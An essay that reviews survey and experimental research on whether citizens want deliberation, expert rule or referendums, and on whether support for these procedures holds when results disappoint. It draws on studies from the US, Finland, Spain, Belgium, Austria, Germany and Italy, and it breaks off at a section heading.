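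The forum also attracted different people from those who usually take part in politics. In the earlier survey, younger people, members of racial minorities and people on lower incomes were more interested, which reverses the usual pattern for voting. In the field experiment, people on lower incomes were again more willing to take part. People with jobs were less willing, probably because the forum's time was fixed, but people with young children were more willing.

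The usual pattern partly returned when people had to attend. Among people who had agreed to take part, white people were somewhat more likely to attend. Education made little difference to who agreed, but attendees were somewhat better educated than people who had refused. The evidence for both differences is weak, and the income pattern stayed reversed. Neblo and colleagues found that, on many measures, attendees resembled the general public more closely than voters do.

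People who trusted the government more were also more willing to take part in politics. This fits the 2008 answers but is hard to reconcile with stealth democracy, which implies that people who trust the government should be happy to leave it alone.

### Why people with stealth attitudes said yes

People who agreed more strongly with the stealth items were also more willing to meet their representative. This surprised Neblo and colleagues because people with strong stealth attitudes had not found a hypothetical forum more attractive when it included their member of Congress, though most people in the survey had.

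Their explanation is that a real invitation changes what people believe about the person who sends it. Someone may think that most members of Congress are corrupt, but when their own representative suggests a date and time, they may decide that this one is better than the rest. To check this, the team invited other people to the same kind of session with an immigration expert instead of the politician. Stealth attitudes made almost no difference to who accepted. That fits the explanation, but only two sessions had an expert.

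Neblo and colleagues conclude that people with stealth attitudes are the ones who want to deliberate when the offer seems genuine. Their results support this only for agreeing to take part. Among people who had agreed, those with strong stealth attitudes were no more likely than the rest to attend. Stealth attitudes also did not differ clearly between the people who attended and everyone else invited.

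### The sunshine items

To check the stealth items for acquiescence bias, Neblo and colleagues wrote four "sunshine items" on the same subjects with the opposite meaning.

| Sunshine item, in shortened form | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Elected officials should discuss and debate things thoroughly before major policy changes | 92% |
| Openness to other people's views and willingness to compromise are important in a diverse country | 83% |
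| Running a government differs in important ways from managing a business | 73% |
| The people and their elected representatives should have the final say, not unelected experts | 80% |

The two sets of statements had almost no correlation (−0.07). If they measured the same attitude from opposite ends, the correlation would be strongly negative. Correcting for acquiescence bias moved it only to −0.12. A simpler check gave the same result, with only 4% of people agreeing with all eight statements.

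Many people agreed with both statements in a pair. In the same survey, 92% wanted officials to debate things thoroughly and 66% said they should stop talking and act, so at least 58% must have agreed with both (92 + 66 − 100).

Neblo and colleagues think both answers are sincere. In their view, the sunshine items measure how people think representative democracy ought to work, while the stealth items measure what they would settle for as an improvement on the present system. An owner with this outlook would most like a committee that discusses repairs honestly and asks for her opinion. If she couldn't have that, she would accept the surveyor. A vote of all the owners would be her third choice, and the present committee her last. She could agree that a committee should debate repairs thoroughly and also that the present one should stop talking and mend the roof.

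The answers could also be shallow. Thorough debate and openness in a diverse country are hard to object to, so people may have agreed with the sunshine items without much thought, just as others may have agreed that officials should take action. When almost everyone agrees with a set of statements, the scores mostly separate mild from strong agreement, which also makes a strong correlation harder to find.

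Neblo and colleagues argue that these answers are more than non-attitudes, because random answers would not predict anything else. The sunshine scores predicted who agreed to meet their representative and, less certainly, who turned up. This is good evidence that some people meant what they said, but it can't show how many, because if Converse was right, the minority with firm views could produce the same correlations by itself.

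The proposed ranking of political systems has less support. It is an inference from answers on the two scales, and people did not have to rank the four systems. Ambivalence would explain the answers without any fixed ranking. Neblo and colleagues themselves say that people reasonably see political talk as a mix of real debate and demagoguery. Someone with this view could agree with either statement, depending on which kind of talk it brings to mind.

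Vague wording also had some effect. In follow-up interviews with a small, unrepresentative group, many people who wanted successful business people to make decisions meant that such people would make good candidates for office. They disliked the idea of oil executives writing energy policy. Agreement with the statement about experts was also weak, with only 13% agreeing when people could answer "neither agree nor disagree".

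Neblo and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed that officials have to debate because they represent people with different interests. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think most people don't accept this, but 84% agreed and 6% disagreed. The 84% is probably too high, because agreeing was again the easy answer. Even so, it suggests that people can recognise a good reason for debate when they see one, even if they don't think of it while complaining about Congress.

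### The gap between backing participation and using it

An hour online with one's own representative is an easy way to participate. A citizens' assembly, in which a group chosen partly by lottery discusses a public question and makes recommendations, usually takes much longer, but many people like the idea. Belga's *Belgians want greater citizen participation in policymaking* describes a study in which more than three-quarters of Belgians were open to joining a citizen panel or a commission that mixes politicians with randomly selected citizens.

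Far fewer people accept when they are invited. Organisers can expect about 5% to respond, according to Haselmayer's *Participation in the Good Council* (2025). Organisers of the Swiss Citizens' Assembly 2025, on the rising cost of healthcare, wrote to about 22,000 people. Of these, 2,004 (about 9%) registered, according to the University of Zurich's *A reflection of the Swiss population that is as diverse as possible*.

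Haselmayer's own case drew a higher response. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn invited 10,000 people to join a council that would discuss the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million of her inheritance. The council met over six weekends and paid members €1,200 for each. Of those invited, 14.2% registered, more than twice the rate for an earlier climate assembly run by the Austrian government, which paid €100 a weekend. Engelhorn's council had no ties to government, so distrust of politicians may have put fewer people off. But it also offered higher pay, received publicity and had a fortune to give away, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

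These percentages are not directly comparable with the 22% in the American experiment. The Americans already belonged to a survey panel, while the European letters went to the general population, including people who never open such letters. But unopened letters alone probably don't explain a gap as wide as the one between 75% and 5% to 14%.

The people who accept also resemble the usual participants in politics more than Neblo and colleagues' findings would suggest. University graduates were 2.3 times as common among those who registered for the Austrian council as in the population, and people with only compulsory schooling were less than half as common. People with above-average incomes were also more likely to register, despite the generous pay. In Switzerland, frequent voters and well-educated people were overrepresented among those who registered. Organisers in both countries used a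 second lottery to correct most of the imbalance, so the assemblies looked much more like the public than the volunteers did.

Supporters of Neblo and colleagues could answer that people turn down these invitations because they don't trust the assembly either. Jacquet interviewed people who had declined to join three Belgian assemblies and found six kinds of reason. Two of them, alienation from politics and a belief that the assembly would have no effect, fit this answer well. The other four were a focus on private life, a lack of confidence in one's own political ability, a dislike of public meetings and a scheduling conflict. More trust would do little for someone who dislikes meetings or is busy that weekend. If any refusal can count as a sign of distrust, low take-up can never be evidence against the theory.

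Van Severen's *Why disillusioned citizens may back referendums in theory but not in practice* describes research with Tessa Haesevoets and Arne Roets in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In a representative survey of 2,205 people, those most cynical about politicians were the most likely to support binding referendums in principle.

The researchers then looked at Kortrijk, a city of about 78,000 people that held three online referendums between 2019 and 2022. Residents voted on holding a monthly car-free Sunday, which of two artworks to put in a square, and raising fines for littering. Voting took far less effort than joining an assembly, but turnout was still low. Uría Veliz's *No need for a monthly car-free Sunday, says Flemish city* reports that 9,880 of about 64,000 eligible people, or fewer than one in six, took part in the car-free Sunday vote. The mayor called the vote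 proof that direct democracy works.

In 2023 the researchers surveyed 773 residents about the three votes, according to *The Irony of the Political Cynic*, the paper behind Van Severen's article. The most cynical residents were less likely to have voted and more critical of the referendums. They also thought the topics less important than other residents did, which explained part of the difference. Even littering, which residents as a whole rated the most important topic, mattered less to the most cynical.

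If people demand referendums mainly to keep selfish politicians in check, as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse believe, the most suspicious residents should have been the most eager to vote. They stayed away instead, which suggests that distrust keeps people from voting and fits Neblo and colleagues' theory better. This isn't a very hard test of either theory, though, because choosing between two artworks gives voters little chance to check anyone's power. The two surveys also had different respondents, and residents had to remember votes from up to four years earlier.

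Van Severen suggests that cynical citizens may dismiss topics chosen by politicians they distrust, and that letting citizens help choose the topics could make referendums more credible. Kortrijk's government chose all three topics, so its experience can't show whether this would work. But it shows how people can support a procedure in general without supporting a particular use of it. People who say they want referendums may be imagining a vote on something they care about.

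Willingness to take part can also depend on small details of the invitation. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities*, studied 14,999 letters inviting Austrians to one-day assemblies in 2023 about how to handle future crises. The usual letter asked for people's ideas and solutions. Another version stressed that people have different views and that the assembly wanted to hear from those who are rarely heard. This version raised the acceptance rate by about 17% in relative terms. But the gain came from people who had finished upper secondary school. Less educated people, whom the researchers had most hoped to attract, responded slightly less well to it than to the usual letter.

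The people who came to these assemblies also felt more in control of their lives than other Austrians, scoring 3.95 on a five-point scale against 3.50 in a survey of the public. The letter about different views attracted people closer to the average, but they still scored above it. People who feel that their efforts make little difference may stay away even when they have no complaint about politicians.

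Low take-up is a serious problem for the claim that most people would take part if given a good opportunity, but it is weaker evidence about whether they value having the opportunity. *Shifting the power balance*, a study of local government, found that people thought decisions more legitimate when citizens had some influence over them, and liked it most when citizens and government decided together. A person can hold that view and still leave the work to others. For example, an owner who never goes to meetings might still object if the committee closed them, and attendance figures would not show that.

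## Whether answers about process agree with one another

Both theories rely on survey answers, and some of those answers may depend more on the question than on the person's views. The strongest evidence for this comes from the Finnish survey that Bengtsson analysed, because it covered the same subject in three formats. After the parliamentary election of April 2011, interviewers questioned 1,298 Finns, and 806 of them also posted back a questionnaire. Respondents agreed or disagreed with some statements, rated several ways of making decisions from worst to best, and twice placed themselves on a scale between two rival decision makers. Bengtsson converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is the middle.

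| Format | Item, in shortened form | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | Important national issues should go to referendums more often | 0.61 |
| Agree or disagree | There should be political discussions for ordinary people, in support of representative democracy | 0.64 |
| Agree or disagree | Finland would run better if independent experts decided, and not politicians or the people | 0.32 |
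| Worst to best | Regularly ask citizens for their opinions | 0.70 |
| Worst to best | Make it easier for people to take part and discuss | 0.72 |
| Worst to best | Let elected politicians decide | 0.63 |
| Worst to best | Let experts in different areas decide | 0.57 |
| Choose between two | Ordinary people (0) or elected representatives (1) | 0.68 |
| Choose between two | Independent experts (0) or elected representatives (1) | 0.71 |

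When people rated the options one at a time, every option scored above the midpoint, and the two about citizens scored highest. When they had to choose, they clearly favoured elected representatives over both ordinary people and experts. Support for experts averaged 0.57 in one format and 0.32 in another. By selecting different results, a journalist could report that the same 806 people wanted more say for citizens, were happy to leave politics to politicians, or were open to rule by experts.

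The "don't know" answers also suggest that the questions produced some of the opinions. On the statement about independent experts, 77 people chose "don't know". The rating question about experts had no such option, and only 17 people left it blank. So at least 60 people who answered "don't know" to the statement gave a number on the rating question. They may have found the rating question easier because it was milder, but some of them probably gave a number without having an opinion.

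Bengtsson thinks the high ratings for everything look like a response bias. Acquiescence bias can't be the whole explanation, because people mostly rejected the statement about independent experts, even though its agree-or-disagree format encourages that bias. Some of the answers also conflict less than they seem to. The two popular items about citizens are about consulting them, so a person could support both and still want politicians to make the decisions.

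The drop in support for experts is harder to explain away. "Experts in different areas" might suggest doctors deciding about vaccines, while the less popular statement is more provocative, putting experts in charge of the whole country and explicitly excluding everyone else. The two items differ in meaning, tone and format, so the survey can't show which difference mattered most.

Finnish researchers had copied their rating questions from a Spanish survey. *What drives process preferences?* (Fernández-Martínez, Alarcón Pérez and Font Fábregas, 2020) reports Spanish ratings from early 2011 in the same format, a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). Experts averaged 7.1, frequent referendums 6.2 and politicians 4.9, whereas Finns had rated politicians above experts. If the format alone had produced the answers, the order should have been the same in both countries.

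### Patterns in a crowd

Bengtsson also used factor analysis to look for patterns in the Finnish answers. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on another, this method treats both items as signs of the same underlying attitude. The analysis found three such attitudes, concerning elected representatives, citizen involvement and experts. Together they accounted for about 58% of the variation in the answers.

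The two expert items fell on the same dimension, even though their averages were far apart. The change of wording lowered nearly everyone's support, but people who were keener than average on experts in one format tended to be keener in the other as well. A survey can therefore be a fair guide to which Finns like the idea of experts deciding more than others do, even if it is a poor guide to how many want it.

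Another study found the same kind of order. For *Who do Europeans want to govern?* (2023), Pilet, Vittori and colleagues gave 21 of the newer items by Hibbing, Theiss-Morse and their co-authors to at least 1,500 people in each of nine European countries. The answers fell along the same five dimensions in every country, which would not happen if people had answered at random. Similar wording may explain part of this, though, because several items begin with "The political power of" and end with "should be increased", and three others ask in slightly different words whether ordinary people are fit to make important decisions.

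Answers from thousands of people can show a pattern even if each person's answers are unreliable. Suppose that half of 1,000 flat owners lean towards voting on repairs and half towards leaving the decision to a surveyor. Their leanings are weak, so each answer has only a 70% chance of matching the owner's leaning. Each owner answers two questions that ask, in different words, whether owners should vote.

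| | Agree with second question | Disagree with second question |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with first question | 290 | 210 |
| Disagree with first question | 210 | 290 |

Of the 500 owners who agree with the first question, 58% agree with the second, compared with 42% of those who disagree with the first. Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide among 1,000 people, so a researcher could rightly conclude that both questions measure the same attitude. Yet 420 owners gave conflicting answers. Their errors cancel out across the group, and the leanings remain visible. But anyone who inferred what a particular owner wanted from a single answer would be wrong 30% of the time.

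Bengtsson looked for types of people using cluster analysis, which groups respondents whose whole sets of answers are similar. This is a stricter test of individuals, because each person's answers have to be consistent with one another. The analysis sorted 657 people into three groups, but the fit was "fairly poor", meaning the members of each group were not very alike and the groups were not very distinct.

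The clearest group consisted of 170 supporters of representative democracy, about a quarter of the people in the analysis. Their views were fairly consistent. They strongly preferred elected representatives to both alternatives and rejected rule by independent experts, with an average of 0.16 on that statement.

The other two groups are harder to describe. Bengtsson labelled one "technocratic government", but its 231 members rated elected politicians (0.68) above experts (0.62) and leaned towards representatives when they had to choose between the two. They stood out for their lack of enthusiasm about involving citizens. The remaining 256 people wanted citizens to have more say, but were also the group most open to rule by independent experts. Bengtsson interprets this as a wish to move power away from politicians, with less concern about who received it.

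A poor fit doesn't prove that people are confused, because their views about process may differ by degree. Height is real and stable, but sorting adults into tall, medium and short would also produce groups that blur into one another. There is also evidence that the Finnish answers were connected to behaviour. In *Ideals and Actions* (2014), Bengtsson and Christensen used the same survey and found a distinct association between people's ideas of how democracy should work and the ways they took part in politics.

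### What people have in mind when they say "experts"

Two people who give the same survey answer may want different things. Fernández-Martínez and Font Fábregas (2017), in *The devil is in the detail*, used surveys from several Western European countries to separate preferences that researchers usually group together. Some people who favour participation want referendums, while others want politicians to respond more closely to public opinion. Similarly, people who support stealth democracy may want government by experts or government run like a business.

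The clearest example comes from a 2015 survey of 1,081 people in Andalusia, in southern Spain. *Experts in Government* (Ganuza and Font, 2020) reports that 46% of them gave at least 8 points out of 10 to letting experts make important political decisions, while only 17% gave that much support to letting those who govern make them. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the public is ready to replace its politicians.

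The same people then chose one of three roles for experts.

| Role for experts | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Listen to them, but don't let them decide | 66.3% |
| Let them take part in decisions directly | 25.6% |
| Do without them | 6.3% |

So at least a fifth of the sample strongly supported letting experts take important decisions but did not choose that role for them. The two answers can be consistent, because someone can think that rule by experts would be good and that advice from experts would be better. But the rating question makes expert government look nearly twice as popular as the choice between roles does. The comparison with politicians was also misleading, because many Andalusians disliked the people in office but not elections, which 62% gave at least 8 points as the best way for citizens to take part in decisions.

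Ganuza and Font also ran ten focus groups in 2015, each with six to eight people of similar backgrounds, and these help explain the figures. Every group criticised the political parties, and most praised knowledge and merit. Young people with little education said experts "know the truth". The main exception was workers in insecure jobs, who thought experts would cut spending without thinking of the people affected. One warned that if the mathematician's sums didn't add up, people like them would end up with nothing.

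But when the groups considered who had the right to rule, even the university students, who were among the keenest on experts, thought the people should choose the government. Some of the students also wanted politicians to pass competitive public examinations. Conservative groups wanted experts to manage much more of the state but did not want a government made up only of experts.

This looks more like ambivalence than an absence of opinion. When people are asked to choose between experts and politicians, they think of corruption and incompetence, and many favour the experts. When they think about elections, they remember another principle they care about. The discussions may also have created some of the agreement, since people who hear a neighbour defend elections may be reluctant to argue for abolishing them.

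In *How Should Political Decisions be Made?*, Rojon reports gloomier results from 81 focus groups in nine countries, including Britain, Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil. Participants discussed whether citizens should make important political decisions instead of elected politicians, and many did not have well-informed or coherent views. The Spanish groups had an easier task in one respect, because people can complain about politicians and praise experts without imagining a new political system.

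### Asking people to think again

If quick answers are the problem, people should answer differently after they have had time to think. Goldberg, Wyss and Bächtiger (2019), in *Deliberating or Thinking (Twice) About Democratic Preferences*, tested this in an online experiment with German citizens. Participants considered four ways of making a decision: elected representatives alone, direct democracy, a dialogue among citizens, and a scheme that combined all three. One version of the experiment was about building a home for asylum seekers, and the other was about speed limits to reduce air pollution, which participants saw as more technical and less important.

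The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group read arguments for and against each scheme and could then discuss them in an online forum. Another read the arguments but did not discuss them. The third only answered the same questions twice. Afterwards, people particularly favoured the combined scheme, and discussion made no detectable difference, even when the researchers separated people who had posted comments from those who had only browsed the forum.

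Goldberg and colleagues found that people's views were already well structured before the experiment, though they had expected poorly formed preferences. People who valued dialogue and direct participation preferred the schemes that offered them, while those who valued efficiency and delegation preferred representatives. The researchers conclude that ordinary surveys may not be so misleading after all.

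The consistency at the start is better evidence for that conclusion than the lack of change. The experiment had 257 people for each issue, or about 86 per group if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Reflection may also have little effect on political opinions of any kind. *Does reason giving affect political attitudes* describes research in which asking people to justify their views had no appreciable effect on how stable or consistent those views were. If reflection rarely changes even weak opinions, a lack of change doesn't show that an opinion is strong.

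The German results also resemble those of the Finnish group that wanted power to move away from politicians. People who were disenchanted with politics preferred any of the three alternatives to representatives alone, but showed no clear preference among them.

### When the issue changes the answer

A general question about who should decide leaves out what the decision is about. Magdalena Wojcieszak's *Preferences for political decision-making processes and issue publics* (2014) used a survey of 2,450 Spaniards to compare preferences about who decides in politics in general with preferences on abortion, immigration and the economy. Respondents wanted more say for citizens on abortion and a larger role for representatives on economic policy. Wojcieszak relates this to an older distinction between "easy" issues, which are largely symbolic, and "hard" ones such as economic policy.

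This supports Achen's point about vague questions, since someone who wants a public vote on abortion but not on interest rates has no single answer to a question about "political decisions". However, the results are averages, so they can't show how many individuals distinguish between issues in this way.

Wojcieszak also found that people with more extreme opinions on an issue were more likely to want citizens directly involved in deciding it. How extreme their opinions were mattered more than how important they thought the issue was. This finding is less reassuring, because it suggests that some preferences about process follow from strong feelings about policy.

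*People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025) reports two studies in which people wanted all three groups involved. In the second, they gave citizens the most influence on ideological issues and experts the most on technical ones. They also thought citizens contributed most to input legitimacy (roughly, whether a decision reflects what people want) and experts to output legitimacy (roughly, whether it works). This is a sensible division of labour, and a survey that made people choose one decision maker for everything would have missed it.

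### Whether wanting a mixture is coherent

These findings support a strong reply to the charge of inconsistency. Most democracies already combine elected politicians, expert advice and some direct participation, so people can reasonably approve of all three. On this view, their answers seem contradictory because researchers treat the three as competing alternatives.

The most detailed evidence comes from five British studies with 1,470 participants in total, reported in *The public's preferred level of involvement in local policy-making* (Haesevoets, Roets and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first asked 200 people to divide the weight in local decisions between citizens and the government. On average, respondents gave citizens 49.6% and the government 50.4%. Fewer than 5% wanted either side to have complete control.

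The 28.5% of people who chose an even split may include some who had no opinion. The next study partly tests this, because each of its 270 participants saw only one arrangement and so had no middle option to pick. The even split still got the highest ratings, though an arrangement that gave citizens three-quarters of the weight did not score clearly lower. "Half each" also sounds fair to people who haven't thought about how it would work. If the owners and the committee have equal weight and disagree about the roof, they still need a way to decide whether to call a roofer.

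The average also obscures differences between people. In a third study, 294 people rated eleven arrangements, ranging from giving citizens no weight to giving them all of it. About a third most liked the government having 70% of the weight, while others preferred equal weight or a larger share for citizens. The researchers had set the software to look for three groups because they expected three, so the number of groups is not a finding. Still, many people who want a mixture clearly disagree about how to divide the weight.

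A much larger study, *Do Citizens Perceive Elected Politicians, Experts and Citizens as Alternative or Complementary* (2020), asked 7,609 Belgians to rate politicians, citizens and experts as possible decision makers on honesty, competence and understanding of people's needs. The researchers sorted the respondents into seven groups. One group, 28.4% of the sample, thought well of both citizens and experts and was less negative than most about politicians. Only 3.2% belonged to a group that was positive about citizens alone, and no group was positive about experts alone.

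This is weaker support for the mixture than it seems, because people can think someone honest and competent without wanting that person to be in charge. The largest group, with 44.6% of the sample, gave close to the average rating on everything. The study attributes this partly to its method, which has trouble dividing people near the average, but people with no firm views would probably fall into this group too.

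One small group of Belgians did distinguish between types of referendum. Those who trusted only citizens showed above-average support for binding referendums but not for consultative ones, which politicians can ignore. We would expect this from people who distrust politicians, and a habit of approving every reform would not produce it.

To want a coherent mixture, people have to know who should advise and who should have the last word, as most of the Andalusians did when they chose a role for experts. A person who wants citizens, politicians and experts "involved" has not said who should do which, and could be disappointed by almost any real arrangement. In an experiment reported in *Beyond parliamentarism* (Vittori, Rojon and Pilet, 2024), Italians liked referendums with no other body involved best, so a mixture is not always the favourite.

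## Whether support for a procedure lasts when its results disappoint

Italians who say they like referendums may be thinking of votes they would win. People can support a referendum on one issue, such as a new tax, or support referendums as a regular way of making decisions. Either kind of support can be instrumental (based on the results they expect) or intrinsic (based on the procedure itself). In a block of flats, an owner might want a vote on replacing the lift because most of her neighbours also want a new one. Her brother upstairs might want votes on everything because the neighbours usually agree with him. His support is more general than hers, but it depends just as much on results and may fade after he loses a few votes. A neighbour who thinks people should vote on anything they have to pay for would want a vote even if she expected to lose.

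### Referendums that people expect to win

Werner (2019), in *If I'll win it, I want it*, tested how far support for a referendum depends on the issue. In July 2017 she surveyed 1,289 Dutch people online. They read a short description of a binding referendum, where all citizens can vote and the government has to follow the result. They then said how much they favoured using such referendums in general and on each of ten proposals, including higher taxes on high incomes, admitting more migrants, larger pensions and banning cars from the town centre. Later, they said whether they agreed with each proposal and whether they thought most others shared their opinion.

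When asked in general terms, 60% favoured binding national referendums on important decisions, and 65% favoured local ones. Support was lower when Werner asked about referendums on ten specific proposals. Only 257 people (20%) opposed none of the ten referendums, and 200 (16%) favoured none. The other 832 (65%) favoured some and opposed others.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because with ten questions a single stray answer can make someone count as a switcher. If everyone had a fixed view for or against referendums, and each answer had a one-in-ten chance of contradicting that view, only about 35% of people would give ten matching answers (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The other 65% would seem to switch.

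Werner's better evidence that the answers weren't random is that people were keener on a referendum when they wanted the proposal, and also when they thought most people shared their opinion. She compared each person's ten answers with one another, so things that stayed the same across all ten, such as age, education or distrust of politicians, can't explain this pattern.

We would expect both effects from someone who cares only about results. Suppose the committee will keep the old lift unless the owners vote to replace it.

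| | Thinks most owners share her opinion | Thinks most owners disagree with her |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a new lift | A vote gets her the new lift | A vote changes nothing |
| Wants to keep the old lift | A vote changes nothing | A vote costs her the old lift |

Moving up a row or left a column improves her prospects by one step, wherever she starts. So wanting the change and having the majority on her side should each add something, and neither effect should depend on the other. Consistent with this, Werner found no clear sign that they did.

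The effects were moderate. Werner's full statistical model, which also included factors such as political trust and education, explained 25% of the variation in people's answers. Without the two instrumental considerations it explained 17%, so they accounted for about a third of what the full model explained. Three-quarters of the variation remained unexplained. Some of that is probably random error, and some may reflect reasons Werner didn't measure.

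Immigration was an exception. People who wanted the Netherlands to admit more migrants were less keen on a referendum about it than people who didn't. Werner attributes this to opponents of immigration tending to favour referendums generally, an attitude that seems to have outweighed the calculation on this issue. Support for referendums in general also predicted support for particular ones across the survey, but controlling for it barely changed the effects of wanting the policy and expecting a majority.

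Part of the pattern may arise because some people, when asked about a referendum on hiring more police officers, simply answer that they want more police. Werner asked about the referendums before the policies to avoid suggesting a connection, but each referendum question still had to name the policy.

People may also take their lead from others. *Cue-taking, populist attitudes, and support for holding a referendum* (Fölsch, Dolezal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this with about 1,100 Austrians and 1,100 Germans in May 2022. Each person chose ten times between two imaginary referendums. The descriptions named the policy and gave the views of the public, independent experts and a political party on whether to hold the vote, all varied at random.

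| Feature of the referendum | Approximate effect on the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| The person agreed with the policy | Up 7.5 to 12.5 points |
| The person disagreed with the policy | Down by a similar amount |
| A party the person liked demanded the vote | Up 6 points |
| Experts or the public supported holding the vote | Up 2.5 points |

The small effect of public opinion doesn't contradict Werner. Respondents were told whether most people wanted a referendum, which is different from how most people would vote in it. Respondents also rated from 0 to 10 how much they supported holding each referendum, but the figures in the table come from their choices between pairs. These figures show which referendum they preferred, but not whether they objected to the other.

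Fölsch and colleagues found no systematic difference between populists and everyone else in how they responded to the descriptions, even though populists might seem the most likely to support referendums on principle. Populists believe that a corrupt elite is thwarting the will of ordinary people, so they should want the people to decide whatever the policy.

### Choosing a vote one expects to lose

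Werner's findings show that people like a referendum more when they expect to win, but not how many turn against one when they expect to lose. Harms and Landwehr (2017), in *Preferences for direct democracy*, come closer to answering this. In 2016 they gave each of about 2,900 Germans one of four issues (assisted suicide, immigration, renewable energy or tax). People chose between a referendum, a decision by parliament, a commission of experts whose recommendation would take effect, and talks between representatives of all the affected groups. They then gave their own opinion on the issue and guessed what most Germans thought.

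The same people had said in 2015 how far they agreed that Germany should have more referendums. Those who fully agreed were about 48 percentage points more likely to choose a referendum for their issue than those who fully disagreed. People who thought most Germans agreed with them on the issue were also about 24 points more likely to choose a referendum than people who thought most Germans disagreed. The published version of the study, *Preferences for Referenda* (2019), calls preferences about procedure "partly instrumental".

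The 24-point figure assumes that expecting to lose puts people off referendums as much as expecting to win attracts them. Harms and Landwehr also ran an analysis without this assumption. Compared with people who saw no clear majority on either side, people who expected to win were about 19 points more likely to choose a referendum, and those who expected to lose were about 8 points more likely. The gap between these two groups was only about 10 points, and the sample was too small to measure it precisely.

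People in this study tended to choose a referendum when they thought the public had a clear view, even if they disagreed with that view. Harms and Landwehr take this as a sign of intrinsic support for referendums, and it is good evidence that many people don't reject votes just because they expect to lose. But some of them may have had little to lose by choosing a referendum, because a person who believes that most of the country disagrees with them may expect to lose in parliament as well.

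On tax and energy, expecting to win or lose made no reliable difference to whether people chose a referendum. But on immigration, soon after the 2015 refugee crisis, people who expected to lose were more than 45 points less likely to choose one than people who expected to win. Intrinsic support for referendums seems to have been weakest on immigration, which was probably the most heated of the four issues and the one where a country would most need that support.

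Harms and Landwehr also found that many people systematically misjudged majority opinion, which led them to support referendums. This support is especially fragile because a referendum would reveal the mistake.

### Judging a decision after losing

Favouring a referendum in advance is easier than accepting a result one dislikes. In August 2021 Vittori and colleagues asked 5,008 Italians to imagine two decisions in Italy, one introducing an inheritance tax and the other legalising soft drugs. They randomly varied who had made each decision, and people rated that way of deciding from 1 (extremely unacceptable) to 7 (extremely acceptable). The researchers sorted people into winners and losers by their answers to earlier questions about a property tax and cannabis use.

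| Who decided | Tax, winners | Tax, losers | Drugs, winners | Drugs, losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 3.87 | 2.58 | 4.76 | 2.96 |
| Parliament after consulting experts | 4.57 | 3.37 | 5.52 | 3.82 |
| A government of experts | 3.60 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 2.76 |
| Citizens in a referendum | 4.72 | 3.34 | 5.11 | 3.88 |

The result mattered more than the procedure. Losers rated a referendum about 1.4 points lower than winners did on the tax, and about 1.2 points lower on drugs. But losers also rated a referendum about 0.8 points higher than a decision by Parliament alone on the tax, and about 0.9 points higher on drugs. So a popular procedure made up for a good part of the disappointment, though not all of it. Even after a referendum, the average loser was below 4, the middle of the scale. (Vittori and colleagues treat 3.5 as the middle, which makes the losers look slightly more content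 than they were.)

Vittori and colleagues conclude that the choice of procedure matters mainly to people who got the policy they wanted, but their figures for referendums don't support this. Replacing Parliament with a referendum raised winners' and losers' ratings by similar amounts on the tax issue. On the drug issue, it raised losers' ratings by 0.9 points and winners' by only 0.3. If people cared only about the policy, losers would have disliked all the procedures equally.

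That supports the hope that a fair procedure can give losers a reason to accept a decision. But the losers may not have valued the popular vote itself. They were about as content when Parliament decided after consulting experts, so they may have objected mainly to politicians deciding on their own. The researchers also counted people exactly in the middle as losers. Leaving them out lowered the losers' rating of a referendum on the tax from 3.34 to 3.07, though the remaining losers still preferred it to a decision by Parliament alone. The participants also did not have to pay the tax.

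### What Germans learned from Brexit

A German election panel happened to survey the same people before and after the British vote to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016, a real case of a disappointing referendum result. The panel questioned 2,725 eligible voters online in eighteen rounds between June 2013 and March 2018. In seven rounds, respondents rated how far they agreed that German citizens should be able to initiate binding national referendums, from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree). One of these rounds was in October 2015, about eight months before the British vote, and the next was in October 2016, four months after it.

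None of these people had voted in the British referendum, and Germany had not held a national referendum since the Weimar Republic, which ended in 1933. The British result gave them no direct reason to change their views about German referendums. But it shocked many EU supporters, who had apparently overestimated how many people agreed with them.

The researchers grouped people by their views on European integration in September 2013, well before the British vote could have influenced them. Among people who wanted more integration, average support for referendums fell from 2.75 to 2.41 in the year that included the vote. Their support had not been falling before then, did not change similarly between any other consecutive survey rounds, and did not recover. Among people who wanted less integration, support stayed mostly flat. Opponents of further integration were 0.33 points more favourable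 to referendums than its supporters in July 2013, and this difference had grown to 0.93 points by September 2017.

The researchers also estimated how much each person's support for referendums changed between the two rounds, controlling for their earlier support, age, income, education and intended party vote. Support fell by about 0.7 points among the strongest supporters of integration and did not change among its strongest opponents. Among people in between, it fell more the more they favoured integration. So losing reduced support but winning did not increase it, perhaps partly because opponents of integration already supported referendums strongly and had less room to move up.

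The change was clearest among people who knew most about politics, those who answered at least eight of nine factual questions correctly. Among the less informed, only very strong supporters of integration clearly became less supportive. These Germans seem to have learned from events, because the coin-tossers in the earlier example, who ignore events and are as likely to move up as down, could not produce this pattern.

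Informed supporters of European integration could have learned from Britain's vote to leave the EU that referendums can go against them, or that referendums are a bad way to decide complicated questions, because campaigns mislead people or too few young people vote. If informed people had all drawn the second lesson, informed opponents of integration should have become less supportive of referendums too, and they did not. But people probably notice the faults of a vote more readily when they dislike the result. Some pro-Europeans may sincerely believe that the campaign was misleading and that this counts against referendums, yet would have paid little attention to that if Britain had voted to stay.

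Some pro-Europeans may also have turned against referendums because they disliked the populists who were demanding them. Fölsch and colleagues found no clear sign that Germans react this way when a party they dislike demands a particular referendum, though they ran their experiment six years later. Pro-Europeans were not simply following the Green Party either, since it had wanted national referendums for forty years and dropped the demand only in 2020.

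This is strong evidence that support for referendums in general is partly instrumental, but most of that support survived. A fall of 0.34 points is modest on a scale from 0 to 4. Even after a referendum produced a result they thought was terrible, supporters of integration still averaged 2.41, on the favourable side of the midpoint.

### How steady general views are over several years

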